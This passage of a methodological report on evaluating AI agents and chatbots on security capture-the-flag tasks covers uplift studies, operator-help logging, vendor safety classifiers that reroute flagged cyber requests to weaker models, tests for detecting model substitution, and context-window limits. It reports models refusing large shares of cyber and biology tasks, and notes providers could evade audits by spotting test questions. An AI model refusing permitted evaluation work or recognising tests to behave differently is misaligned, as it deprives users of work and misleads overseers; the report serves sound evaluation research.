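| RAND researchers | Chatbot | Not run | Not run |
| RAND researchers | Claude Code | Not run | Solved every challenge |

Three of the missing cells differ from the retest in a single factor. Testing researchers with the 4.6 models in a chatbot would show the effect of the interface, and testing them with Opus 4.1 in Claude Code would show the effect of the newer models. Testing new participants with the 4.6 models in Claude Code would show whether novices get the same result. As in the two-by-two grid of models and interfaces, the factors may interact. For instance, a good chatbot might help an expert far more than a novice.

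The university contest results suggest that the model could account for a good part of the change. In Claude Code, the number of puzzles solved ranged from three with Haiku 3.5 to 11 with Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1, one of the models from RAND's trial, solved eight. But the contest used different puzzles from RAND's, so this score cannot substitute for a result missing from RAND's table.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is plausible, given how simple the prompts were, but they didn't test it on novices. All four researchers had worked on the original trial, so they knew the challenges and were probably better than a beginner at telling a hung process from a slow one. One model also built on progress that a different model had made on a target in an earlier run. RAND draws a lesson about attackers from this, but for an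 evaluator it means that the later solve was not independent. Restoring the target to its original state before each run would prevent this.

The trial and the retest may also inform different decisions. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. One complained that readers confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use the same model after years of practice. RAND's trial is better evidence about people in late 2025, while the retest is better evidence about what becomes possible once using an agent takes little skill.

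### When teams choose their own tools

Contest data covers far more people than either RAND study, but the participants were not randomly assigned. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams. They competed for 72 hours in November 2025 on the same 36 challenges. Of the AI teams, 87 solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the human-only teams. The company reports that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only rate.

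That ratio falls to 2.84 among the top quarter of teams on each side, 2.3 among the top tenth and 1.69 among the top twentieth, which is only six teams on the AI side. One human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box interprets the decline as showing that AI helps weaker teams more. The ratio could also fall because the strongest human-only teams had little room to improve on their scores, or because the AI side attracted fewer casual entrants.

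The company calculated the headline ratio by dividing the AI solve rate by the human rate for each challenge and then averaging the results, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. Suppose AI teams solve 40% and 6% on two challenges, while human teams solve 20% and 1%. The ratios are 2 and 6, with an average of 4. Averaging the solve rates first gives 23% for AI teams and 10.5% for human teams, a ratio of 2.2.

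Selection effects are easier to see in Hack The Box's 2026 contest. According to the company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 54 teams had registered agent accounts, including 17 of the top 25. The company says this does not prove that agents caused the stronger results. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* points out that agents mostly worked alongside the people who least needed help. If strong teams are more likely to bring agents, teams with agents would lead the table even if the agents contributed nothing.

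Agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags, but this doesn't measure how much work the agents did, because a person could have submitted a flag that an agent found, or the reverse. Hack The Box uses the data to advise investing in both AI and skilled staff, and it has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells training for security teams. Neither contest compares agents with web chats, so the data can't show which interface makes better use of a person.

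### How to record and limit human help

Before any runs, the evaluator should write down what an operator may do. If the aim is to measure the model or the product, the four kinds of help below need different treatment.

| Kind of help | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Returning the full output of a command, or approving a command under a fixed rule | As unaided, if the operator keeps to the script |
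| Repair | Restarting a hung process, or replacing a missing task file | Repeat the run if the test equipment was at fault; otherwise report it as a separate kind of help |
| Direction | Telling the model to abandon an approach | As aided from that point |
| Content | Naming the flaw, or supplying part of a solution | As aided from that point |

A relay script should fix the exact words the operator uses in routine situations. If the model asks whether to go on, the operator might always reply "continue". If it proposes two approaches, the operator tells it to choose. The operator should give both systems the same replies, including when a CLI agent stops to ask a question. Operators should not know the solutions, since someone who does can give a hint even with a short question such as "Are you sure?"

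Direction and content belong in a separate condition with a limit, such as two interventions per task of at most one sentence each. Before the first intervention, the evaluator can save a copy of the conversation and working files, then continue one run with the hint and another without it, on the same remaining budget. If both find the flag, the hint probably wasn't necessary. The two late solves in the university contest lacked this control. It is easier to set up in a CLI agent than in a web chat, where the evaluator may have to start a new conversation and wait for the model to get stuck again.

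The log should record the time of each intervention, the exact words or action, the kind of help, the reason for it, and whether the operator had seen a solution. Screen recordings are useful for web chats because they also capture deleted prompts, retries and time spent reading. The evaluator can then apply CSAW's rule and accept a flag only if the recorded steps lead to it. Someone other than the operator should check this, without knowing which interface the evaluator expects to do better.

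Using more than one operator matters as much as using enough tasks. Suppose operators' average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. With n operators, their differences add a standard error of

10 / √n points

to the estimated average. That is 10 points with one operator and 5 with four, however many tasks they attempt. Each operator should use both interfaces on different tasks, with the assignment and order chosen at random. Otherwise, a skilled operator who handles only the CLI agent would make it look better than it is.

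Uplift studies need a different approach, because a script would remove the behaviour they are meant to measure. Participants should word their own prompts, and the evaluator should record their security experience and AI experience separately. A short common training session can narrow the differences in AI skill, though it makes the participants less typical of untrained users. Paskov and colleagues also list changes to the AI system during a study as a threat, and versioned snapshots as one remedy. Such changes are particularly likely in a trial of several months, like RAND's, so each participant's log should include the date and whatever version information the product provides.

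The write-up should report both the aided and unaided scores, the number of operators, and the human minutes per task. In the invented comparison of 40 tasks, the CLI agent solved 24 and the web chat 14. Suppose the logs show that two of the agent's solves and five of the chat's came after an operator suggested a new approach. The unaided scores are then 22 and 9, and the gap grows from 25 to 32.5 percentage points.

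## Finding out which model produced the answers

An operator who follows a relay script exactly may still be testing a different model from the one named on the screen. That name is usually just the model the user selected, and vendors have several ordinary reasons to serve a different one.

Many model names are aliases that a vendor can point at a newer version. For example, gpt-5.2 is an alias, while gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 refers to one dated version. Two runs a month apart can therefore use different versions under the same alias.

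Some products also select models automatically. According to *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, ChatGPT's Plus and Go users get 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours and are then switched to a smaller "mini" model. An operator who relays one message a minute would reach that limit after two hours and 40 minutes. The post claims ChatGPT gives no notice of the switch, but an evaluator should check this on the account itself.

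An agent may hand small jobs to a cheaper model. In *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, a member of OpenAI's forum reported finding GPT-5.4 Mini in their usage record while working with GPT-5.5, and concluded that Codex was secretly downgrading them. Delegating subtasks to the smaller model would produce the same record, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

Vendors can also retire a model from an app earlier than from the API. According to a reply in the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, subscribers can no longer use those two models in Codex, but API customers can. Anyone repeating a subscription run that used one of them would have to change either the model or the way they access it.

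Safety fallback matters most here because the classifiers are designed to detect security tasks. Operators can see a refusal, such as those in RAND's trial, but a fallback can produce an ordinary-looking answer from a weaker model.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability, a level in its safety framework that requires extra safeguards. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two monitors: a fast classifier that picks out content about security, and a second model that rates how risky that content is. OpenAI tuned them to miss as little as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 24.1% of the responses flagged by the second monitor were high-risk or harmful. The second monitor is likely to flag CTF solutions because they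 closely resemble real attacks.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* states that flagged traffic went to GPT-5.2 and that the checks applied to whole accounts, though OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Under account-wide checks, an evaluator who ran exploitation puzzles in the morning could have had GPT-5.2 answering harmless cryptography questions in the afternoon.

OpenAI disclosed the rerouting in stages. On launch day, 5 February, the system card mentioned routing some high-risk traffic to "a less capable model" without naming it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, said only that security work "may be impacted" by the monitors. The undated *Cyber Safety* page named the model and said that an alpha version of Codex CLI displayed a notice and that other clients would do so within days.

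In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News forum post, a subscriber reports that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different. They switched on detailed logging and found gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 in the model field of a response dated 12 February. They later reported that the rerouting had come back even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

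Four days after that log entry, Matin (2026) added a warning to *codex api*, part of Codex's public code, for any turn in which the server reported a different model from the one requested. Security-task scores obtained through the ordinary CLI before mid-February are therefore hard to attribute to GPT-5.3-Codex unless the evaluator kept the raw responses.

There is less evidence about OpenAI's newer models. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), from the same blog as the post on downgrades, describes warning banners, slower responses and blocked work for security engineers in August 2026. Slowing or blocking a request affects a score differently from rerouting it, so an evaluator has to find out which of these applies to the model under test.

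### Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer as a fallback if a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of security organisations.

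According to Anthropic, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all kinds of work, so it is a poor guide to how often they trigger on a security benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the benchmarking company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's own cyber evaluations, which blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. With fallback on, a Fable 5 score on such tasks would have mostly measured Opus 4.8's performance.

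The API, by contrast, returned a refusal unless the developer had enabled fallback, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). The refusal came with status code 200, which normally means success, so a script that checked only for error codes would have recorded a completed request. Developers also had to enable fallback in every request. The code that handles a retry button or returns a tool's output often builds its own request, and if that code left out the setting, a single run could contain both refusals and fallbacks.

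In Claude Code and the web chat, the switch happened automatically. The same flagged puzzle could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 in both products and a refusal in an evaluator's own scaffold. This is a particular problem for the plain-loop baseline, which usually runs through the API.

Anthropic still takes this approach with newer models. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* covers Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, while a separate page covers Fable. Flagged cyber requests to either Opus model may fall back to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label on the response with the name of the model that answered. On the API, developers still have to set up fallback themselves.

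Several of these rules affect how to run a test:

- The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. A puzzle file can trigger a fallback even if the operator's prompt was harmless.

- After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. A second puzzle in the same conversation would start on Opus 4.8.

- Generating exploits, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for flaws can trigger a fallback, while scanning source code remains allowed. Scores for two categories of puzzle may therefore come from two different models.

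- Anthropic is taking "account trust signals" into account as it refines the classifiers, so two evaluators with identical tasks may get different fallback rates.

- Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

The last setting is useful for testing the model itself, because the run stops at a clear point and no other model works on the task. A test of the product as shipped should leave model switching on. Some institutes test with the classifiers turned off, which measures the model better but describes a system the public cannot use.

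### Scoring flagged tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks and a classifier flags 30 of them at the first message. The selected model solves 56 of the other 70. The fallback model answers the 30 flagged tasks and solves nine of them.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback model's answers | (56 + 9) / 100 | 65% | The product with automatic switching on |
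| Count refusals as failures | 56 / 100 | 56% | The API without fallback |
| Drop flagged tasks | 56 / 70 | 80% | The selected model on tasks that raised no flag |

If the web chat automatically switches models after a flag and the evaluator's API scaffold does not, the web chat scores 65% and the scaffold scores 56%. The nine-point gap comes entirely from how each route handles a flag, though it could be mistaken for an effect of the chat interface.

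None of the three scores is the selected model's own score on all 100 tasks. That depends on how many of the flagged tasks it would have solved, which could be anything from none to all 30. With n tasks, f of them flagged, and s solved among the rest:

s/n ≤ selected model's own score ≤ (s + f)/n

The limits here are 56% and 86%. The gap between them is the share of tasks flagged, so running more tasks of the same kind would not narrow it. Random variation between runs adds further uncertainty.

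OpenAI uses the upper limit for some safety decisions. In the biology section of its system card, it explains that it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. This is sensible if the main worry is underestimating the model, but a product score calculated this way would be misleading.

Dropping the flagged tasks gives the right success rate only if the selected model would have solved 80% of those as well. Evaluators can check this by running the fallback model on all 100 tasks. Suppose it solves 42 of the 70 unflagged tasks, or 60%, but only 30% of the flagged ones. The flagged tasks are harder, at least for that model, so 80% is probably too high. If the selected model's success rate also halved on the flagged tasks, it would solve 12 of those 30 and 68% overall. This estimate assumes that the same tasks are hard for both models, so it should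 accompany the limits, not replace them.

Independent evaluators of Fable 5 treated fallback answers differently. The Batch reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely used index of model performance, counted Opus 4.8's answers. About 8% of its tasks fell back, and the blended score of 64.9 put Fable 5 first. Vals AI published scores both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures. Its overall index barely changed, from 75.14% with fallback to 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The effect on a cyber benchmark is likely to be closer to that on GPQA Diamond than to that on the overall index, because the classifiers flag a large share of cyber tasks.

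*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long agent tasks, reported results separately for tasks that only Fable 5 had worked on. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these in Claude Code, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% on all tasks. The evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If 35% had been diverted, the overall pass rate would be about 21% rather than 22.0%, so these figures probably come from slightly different sets of tasks.

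*Agents' Last Exam* compared other models on the same untouched tasks, which avoids the common mistake of comparing scores from different sets of tasks. In the invented example, comparing 80% on 70 tasks with a rival's score on all 100 would be unfair, because the other 30 tasks may be harder and only the rival's score would include them.

### A flag midway through an agent run

The example assumed that one model worked on each task from start to finish. In an agent run, however, a classifier may flag step 31 of 40, after the selected model has explored the target and written half an exploit. The fallback model then continues from that work, so a solve can't be credited to either model alone. The fallback model's nine solves out of 30 could overstate its ability if it started from useful notes, or understate it if it started from a bad plan.

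Longer runs are also more likely to be flagged. If each step has an independent 1% chance of triggering a fallback, the chance of at least one fallback is 3% over three steps and 39% over 50. A CLI agent that works in many small steps could therefore switch models far more often than a web chat that receives the task in three messages, even with identical classifiers. Real steps are not independent, and a step that contains a working exploit is much more likely to be flagged than one that lists files. Fallback may therefore affect the runs that were closest to success, and dropping flagged runs would then remove many that the selected model was about to finish.

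When an agent divides work among subagents (separate instances of the model with their own tasks), a flag affects only one of them. Bricken and colleagues explain that in Claude Code the affected subagent moves to Opus while the rest of the session stays on Fable 5. The switch can also happen mid-message, in which case the API keeps the text Fable 5 has already produced and Opus 4.8 continues from there.

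The evaluator should record the step at which each switch occurred. If the selected model had recovered the flag before the switch, the solve is its own. Otherwise, the evaluator should count the task as flagged when calculating the limits. Running the fallback model alone on the same tasks from the beginning would help show how much the inherited work contributed.

### Response fields, logs and pinned versions

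The easiest check is to save what the server reports about each response. In the Claude API, the model field names the model that answered, and usage.iterations lists each attempt within the turn. Bricken and colleagues recommend usage.iterations as the definitive check. Once a conversation has fallen back, later turns may go straight to Opus 4.8 with no marker of a switch in their text. Similarly, if a classifier blocks a streamed reply before any text arrives, the stream begins with the fallback model's answer.

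For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI made the responding model visible in API request logs. Codex at first looked for the model's name in both the header and the body of the response. *Commit graph* (2026), a list of changes to the code, includes a later change that removed the check on the body and relied on the header. It is safest to save both the header and the body.

These fields show a switch only when the vendor reports it, as in the Codex and Fable cases. They can't prove which network ran, because the vendor fills them in. Web chats don't have these fields, and the closest equivalent is the label that Claude's apps put on a response after a fallback.

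Event logs are more convenient for long runs. On 17 February 2026, the developers of *codex-protocol* (2026), the part of Codex that defines its messages, added an event called model/rerouted for other programs to read. *Feat: add model reroute notification* lists its contents as the original model, the new model, the conversation, the turn and the reason. The only reason defined then was high-risk cyber activity, though the developers intended to use the event for other causes, such as capacity. Claude Code also recorded Fable 5's fallbacks as separate events rather than in the answers, so evaluators had to search the logs for them. A log without such an event is good evidence that the model wasn't switched only if the installed version could record one, which is another reason to save version numbers.

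Pinning a version means requesting a model by a dated name instead of an alias. This prevents the vendor from switching the request to a newer release, and it lets others request the same version until the vendor retires it. Pinning does not prevent a safety fallback. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee identical behaviour either. A provider may change how it runs a model in a way that alters the outputs and still regard it as the same model. Web chats generally don't offer pinning, so the evaluator can record only the displayed name and the date.

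Asking a model for its name is not a reliable way to identify it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. With a suitable system prompt, every substitute model tested claimed to be the model it had replaced.

### Reference prompts and statistical tests

An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on the vendor's account can test the outputs. A simple test is to send the same prompts before, during and after the evaluation, each in a fresh conversation, and see whether the answers change. Since a model's answers vary anyway, each prompt needs to be repeated several times.

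Well-chosen prompts make this much cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces B3IT, which looks for prompts where the model's top candidates for the next token are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the model can then change its output, so comparing short outputs over time reveals the change. The method matched the accuracy of tests that have some access to the model's internals, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only outputs. It doesn't identify the new model, and it works best at low temperature, a setting that reduces randomness and that web chats usually don't offer.

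Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed for APIs, compares two sets of answers. One comes from a trusted reference, such as the published weights of an open model, and the other from the API under test. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

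It then compares the average agreement within each set, written k(P,P) for the reference and k(Q,Q) for the API, with the average agreement between the sets:

distance = k(P,P) + k(Q,Q) − 2·k(P,Q)

Suppose answers within each set agree at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sets agree at only 8. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8. If one model wrote both sets, agreement between them should also be about 12, and the distance about zero. To find out whether a distance of 8 could be due to chance, the evaluator can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance of at least 8.

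With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning it typically detected about three-quarters of altered models. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. When comparing text by character, which works across models with different tokens, the test detected every full model swap except some within the Llama family, where it caught about 75%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

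A difference in outputs doesn't show that the provider has switched models. Some altered endpoints were further from the reference than an entirely different model would have been, and quantization or a faulty setting could have been the cause. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the model is the same either, since a test with 77.4% power misses nearly a quarter of the alterations.

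Outsiders have no weights to use as a reference for closed models such as GPT or Claude. They can compare an API's current outputs with its earlier ones, which shows whether the API has changed but not whether it served the right model to begin with. Making this comparison in a web chat, with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, takes 250 new conversations for the reference and another 250 for the test. A new system prompt or a saved memory could also change the outputs even if the model stayed the same.

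Several later methods are designed to reduce false alarms, but most have their own requirements. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API's answers with those of a reference model. According to *DiFR* (2025), this requires a local copy of the model with access to its token probabilities, which rules out closed models. *KBF* (2026) compares models' most likely answers to questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Changes in how a provider runs the model affect these answers far less often than they affect the results of Model Equality Testing.

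*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for providers that send only some requests to a substitute model. It looks for individual responses that would be unusual for the claimed model at any reasonable temperature. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of requests went to a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

Agent sessions are harder to test because the model's answers depend on everything that came before. *Contagious Fingerprints* branched conversations at the fifth turn and sent test questions, such as requests for random numbers. Every substitute model was detectable, even three turns after it took over. But a standard Model Equality Test that used fresh conversations as its reference also rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of repetitions. Taking reference answers from similar conversations reduces these false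 rejections. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the model's choice of tools instead of its text, since many agent services return only the action and their hidden prompts alter the wording.

Most of this research assumes that a provider substitutes a cheaper model to save money. Such a provider could avoid detection by recognising test questions and sending them to the real model. A classifier in *Contagious Fingerprints* identified 98% of several kinds of test question while mistaking only 1% of ordinary requests for tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists robustness to this kind of evasion among the requirements for an audit.

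These tests can catch account-wide rerouting like OpenAI's in February 2026, but they would miss a safety fallback triggered by a single request, even when the provider has no intent to deceive. Reference prompts are usually harmless, so the selected model answers them correctly while another model handles the CTF tasks. To detect this kind of fallback, the evaluator needs the response fields or event logs from the CTF runs themselves and, in a web chat, a screen recording that captures every notice and model label.

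## Handling context length that is unknown or managed by the product

Two systems can run the same model but give it different amounts of the task to read. A web chat transcript contains everything the person typed and attached, but it doesn't show how much of that text the model still received late in a long conversation.

### Three meanings of context length

"Context length" can refer to any of these quantities:

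- The model's maximum: the context window that the network itself supports.

- The product's limit: the cap that a chat plan or CLI agent applies, which may be far below the model's maximum.

- The delivered text: what the model received for one request, after the product added its instructions and cut, searched or summarised the rest.

Only the delivered text can affect an answer, and it is the hardest of these to find out. The product's limit has to cover more than the task:

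room for the task = product limit − instructions and tool descriptions − memories − reasoning and reply

OpenAI's *Pricing* lists similar deductions for ChatGPT in a footnote and states that the remaining room may change with the features in use and the content of saved memories. In June 2026, the page listed a 27,000-token window for free users of the Instant model, with room for about 12 pages of their own text. At 500 words per page and four tokens for every three words, 12 pages is about 8,000 tokens, less than a third of the window.

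CLI agents lose context space in the same way. Vaughan (2026) explains in *The Context Window Gap* that Codex adds the tool descriptions from every attached MCP server to the context on each turn, although newer versions can load them only when needed. An evaluator who attaches many security tools may therefore leave less room for the code under test.

### Published limits and missing ones

The table compares context limits at two vendors, in thousands of tokens (K). The ChatGPT figures come from AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), a third-party guide that took them from OpenAI's plan table. Vaughan (2026) gives a dated history of the Codex limit, and OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the API limits. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from two third-party guides, SubChoice and Claude World's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

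| Product | Limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, instant models | 27K on Free; 54K on Go, Plus and Business; 128K on Pro and Enterprise | September 2026 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning models | 256K on Go, Plus, Business and Enterprise; 400K on Pro | September 2026 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 372K, then 272K | Changed on 13 July 2026 |
| OpenAI API, GPT-6 Astra | 1,050K, with at most 922K of input | September 2026 |
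| Claude web chat | 200K on Pro and Max; up to 500K on Enterprise; no published figure for Free | Spring 2026 |
| Anthropic API, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000K | March 2026 |

The API offers a 1,050K context window for GPT-5.6 models, about four times what Codex gives GPT-5.6 Sol. But a web chat can have as much input room as a CLI agent. For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI help page listed ChatGPT Pro's 400K window as 272K of input and 128K of output, and that input allowance equals Codex's current cap. The same page listed the 256K window on other paid plans as 128K of input and 128K of output, so an evaluator who assumed 256K of input would have overestimated it by a factor of two.

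OpenAI's pages have also listed conflicting context lengths. The GPT-5.5 help page listed 16K for free users, while the pricing page listed 27K. The help page listed 256K for the Thinking model on all paid plans, while the Enterprise page listed 196K. Some of these differences may just reflect updates at different times.

OpenAI's current help pages, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, explain which models each plan includes but give no figures for how much text those models can receive, so the conflict does not arise there.

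A session can run out of room before it reaches even a published cap. According to lin-guanguo's *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, Codex treats 95% of the window as usable by default, or 258,400 tokens of a 272,000-token cap. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Context Compaction* that the code also limits the compaction threshold to 90% of the window, or 244,800 tokens, but a later diagram by Vaughan shows compaction at about 258,000. The session log can show where compaction happened in a particular run. The date of the run also matters, because GPT-5.6 Sol's window in Codex differed by 100,000 tokens between two runs on 10 and 15 July 2026.

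### A codebase in a chat and in a terminal

Security tasks often depend on details in widely separated parts of a program. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a program that reads a message whose second byte states how much data follows. One function checks that the message contains that much data, and another copies the data into an eight-byte buffer. A model that reads only the check could conclude that the program handles lengths safely. The copying code shows the danger, but not the conditions that a message must meet to reach it.

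A web chat may not put a whole uploaded codebase into the prompt. If it uses retrieval, it searches the files for passages that seem relevant to the question and gives the model only those. When a vulnerability depends on two functions, a question about unsafe copying could retrieve the function that copies the data but not the other one. If the model then missed the vulnerability, the error would look like a failure of reasoning, even though the model never received the other function.

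A CLI agent can search the folder, open a function, and then look up whatever calls it. It doesn't need to fit the whole codebase into its context window, but everything it opens and the output of every command take up room. A chat with a code sandbox can work the same way if the model searches the files with commands. The evaluator should check the transcript for searches and opened files, since an upload button doesn't show how the product handled the upload.

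### Sixty turns and a compaction

Suppose a product has a 200,000-token context window, instructions and tool descriptions take up 20,000 tokens, and each turn adds 3,000. A turn here means one request to the model and the tool output that follows, which is much shorter than what Codex calls a turn.

(200,000 − 20,000) / 3,000 = 60 turns

The window is full after 60 turns. Under the same assumptions, other limits would allow the following number of complete turns.

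| Usable tokens | Corresponding limit | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | ChatGPT Free, instant model | 2 |
| 54,000 | ChatGPT Plus, instant model | 11 |
| 258,400 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, after 13 July 2026 | 79 |
| 922,000 | GPT-6 Astra in the API, maximum input | 300 |

These counts are generous because they leave no room for a long final answer. One careless command can also produce 90,000 tokens of output, which would take as much room as 30 ordinary turns. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* includes a Codex setting that limits how much of a tool's output the session stores, with an example value of 12,000 tokens. The limit saves space in the context window, but the omitted output may include a line the agent needs.

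A larger window helps only if the budget allows the agent to fill it. The scaffold resends the earlier text with every request, so the total input over 60 turns is:

60 × 20,000 + 3,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 59) = 6.51 million tokens

If the evaluator sets a cap of 2.5 million tokens and counts the resent text, the run ends after 35 turns, with the window less than two-thirds full. A dollar cap can have a similar effect. In the API, GPT-6 Astra's input price doubles for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens.

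The amount of text per turn also depends heavily on the scaffold. Comparing three coding agents, Vats and Golev attribute the fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task mainly to the amount of text per turn, since OpenCode took only about 1.2 times as many turns as Goose. But their figures for one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, work out to only about 750 tokens per turn for Goose. That seems too low for an agent that resends its instructions and history, so Goose's reported total may omit some of the text. Vats and Golev also list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap. Before comparing token counts from two scaffolds, evaluators should check that both count resent text.

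In the 200,000-token example, compaction at 90% would occur after turn 54. According to Vaughan, Codex then keeps the user's messages and a new summary, and discards the model's earlier replies, tool results and the contents of files it had read. A later compaction also drops the previous summary, so a detail survives only if every new summary includes it. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has only a 73% chance of surviving three.

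The message-copying example shows how such a loss could affect a result.

1. At turn 12, the agent reads the first function and notes that the program rejects any message containing less data than it claims.
2. At turn 30, it finds the copy into the eight-byte space and plans to test it with nine bytes.
3. After turn 54, compaction removes both files from the context. The summary mentions the eight-byte space but omits the check.
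4. At turn 56, the agent builds a test message that is too short. With two bytes of header and nine of data, it needs 11 bytes. The program rejects the message before it reaches the copy.
5. The agent either rereads the first function, which costs tokens, or concludes that the copy is safe and moves on.

If a model makes a mistake because a check it read earlier is no longer in its context, an evaluator who reads only the last few turns would probably call it a reasoning error. A command-line agent can recover the check by rereading the file, which is still on disk. It may not be able to recover a reply from a server that has since changed, and it may repeat failed approaches if it has no record of them. In a chat without a sandbox, the person may have to paste the missing text again.

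Truncation cuts text without replacing it with a summary. For models from other providers, Codex writes the summary on the user's computer, and lin-guanguo notes that if the text is too long to summarize, Codex removes the oldest items instead. Cutting the oldest text is especially risky in a chat, where the first message often contains the task.

An evaluator can test whether window size explains a CLI agent's lead over a web chat. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists separate settings for Codex's context window and the token count that triggers compaction. Vaughan reports that changing the window has broken automatic compaction in some versions, so lowering the trigger is safer. The evaluator could set the trigger to 128,000 tokens and rerun the same tasks. If the score stays the same, a 128,000-token input limit is unlikely to be the main reason for the chat's lower score. The test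 doesn't cover retrieval, because a chat that gives the model the wrong passages would do badly at any window size.

### Where four agents spent their tokens

Lu and colleagues examined 200 runs on CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in open-source programs. Each agent received the source code and a starting point, and had two hours to produce an input that crashed the program. Four agents attempted each of ten tasks five times, once unmodified and once with each of four methods meant to save tokens. The table shows the unmodified runs. A crash is confirmed if the same input does not crash the repaired program.

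| Agent | Model | Tasks with a crash | Tasks with a confirmed crash | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 8 | $8.58 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 5 | $21.06 |
| Cybench agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 3 | $49.34 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 | 5 | $21.43 |

OpenCode, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent all used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so differences among them come from the scaffold or from chance. OpenCode succeeded twice as often as the other two, at less than half the cost. With ten tasks and one run each, McNemar's test gives p = 0.063 when comparing OpenCode with either of them. But the gap persisted with the token-saving methods. Across all five conditions, OpenCode succeeded in 50 of 50 runs, the Cybench agent in 21 and EnIGMA in 19.

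Lu and colleagues suggest that the Cybench agent and EnIGMA lose useful context because they simply truncate their history. This is plausible, but the scaffolds differ in other ways. For instance, OpenCode rejects badly formed tool calls before running them. In 17 runs each, the Cybench agent and EnIGMA apparently never tested a candidate input, and truncation is only one possible reason.

The researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.5 because that model refused fewer of these tasks. Any difference between Codex and the other three could therefore come from the model, and the cost comparison also depends on the two companies' prices.

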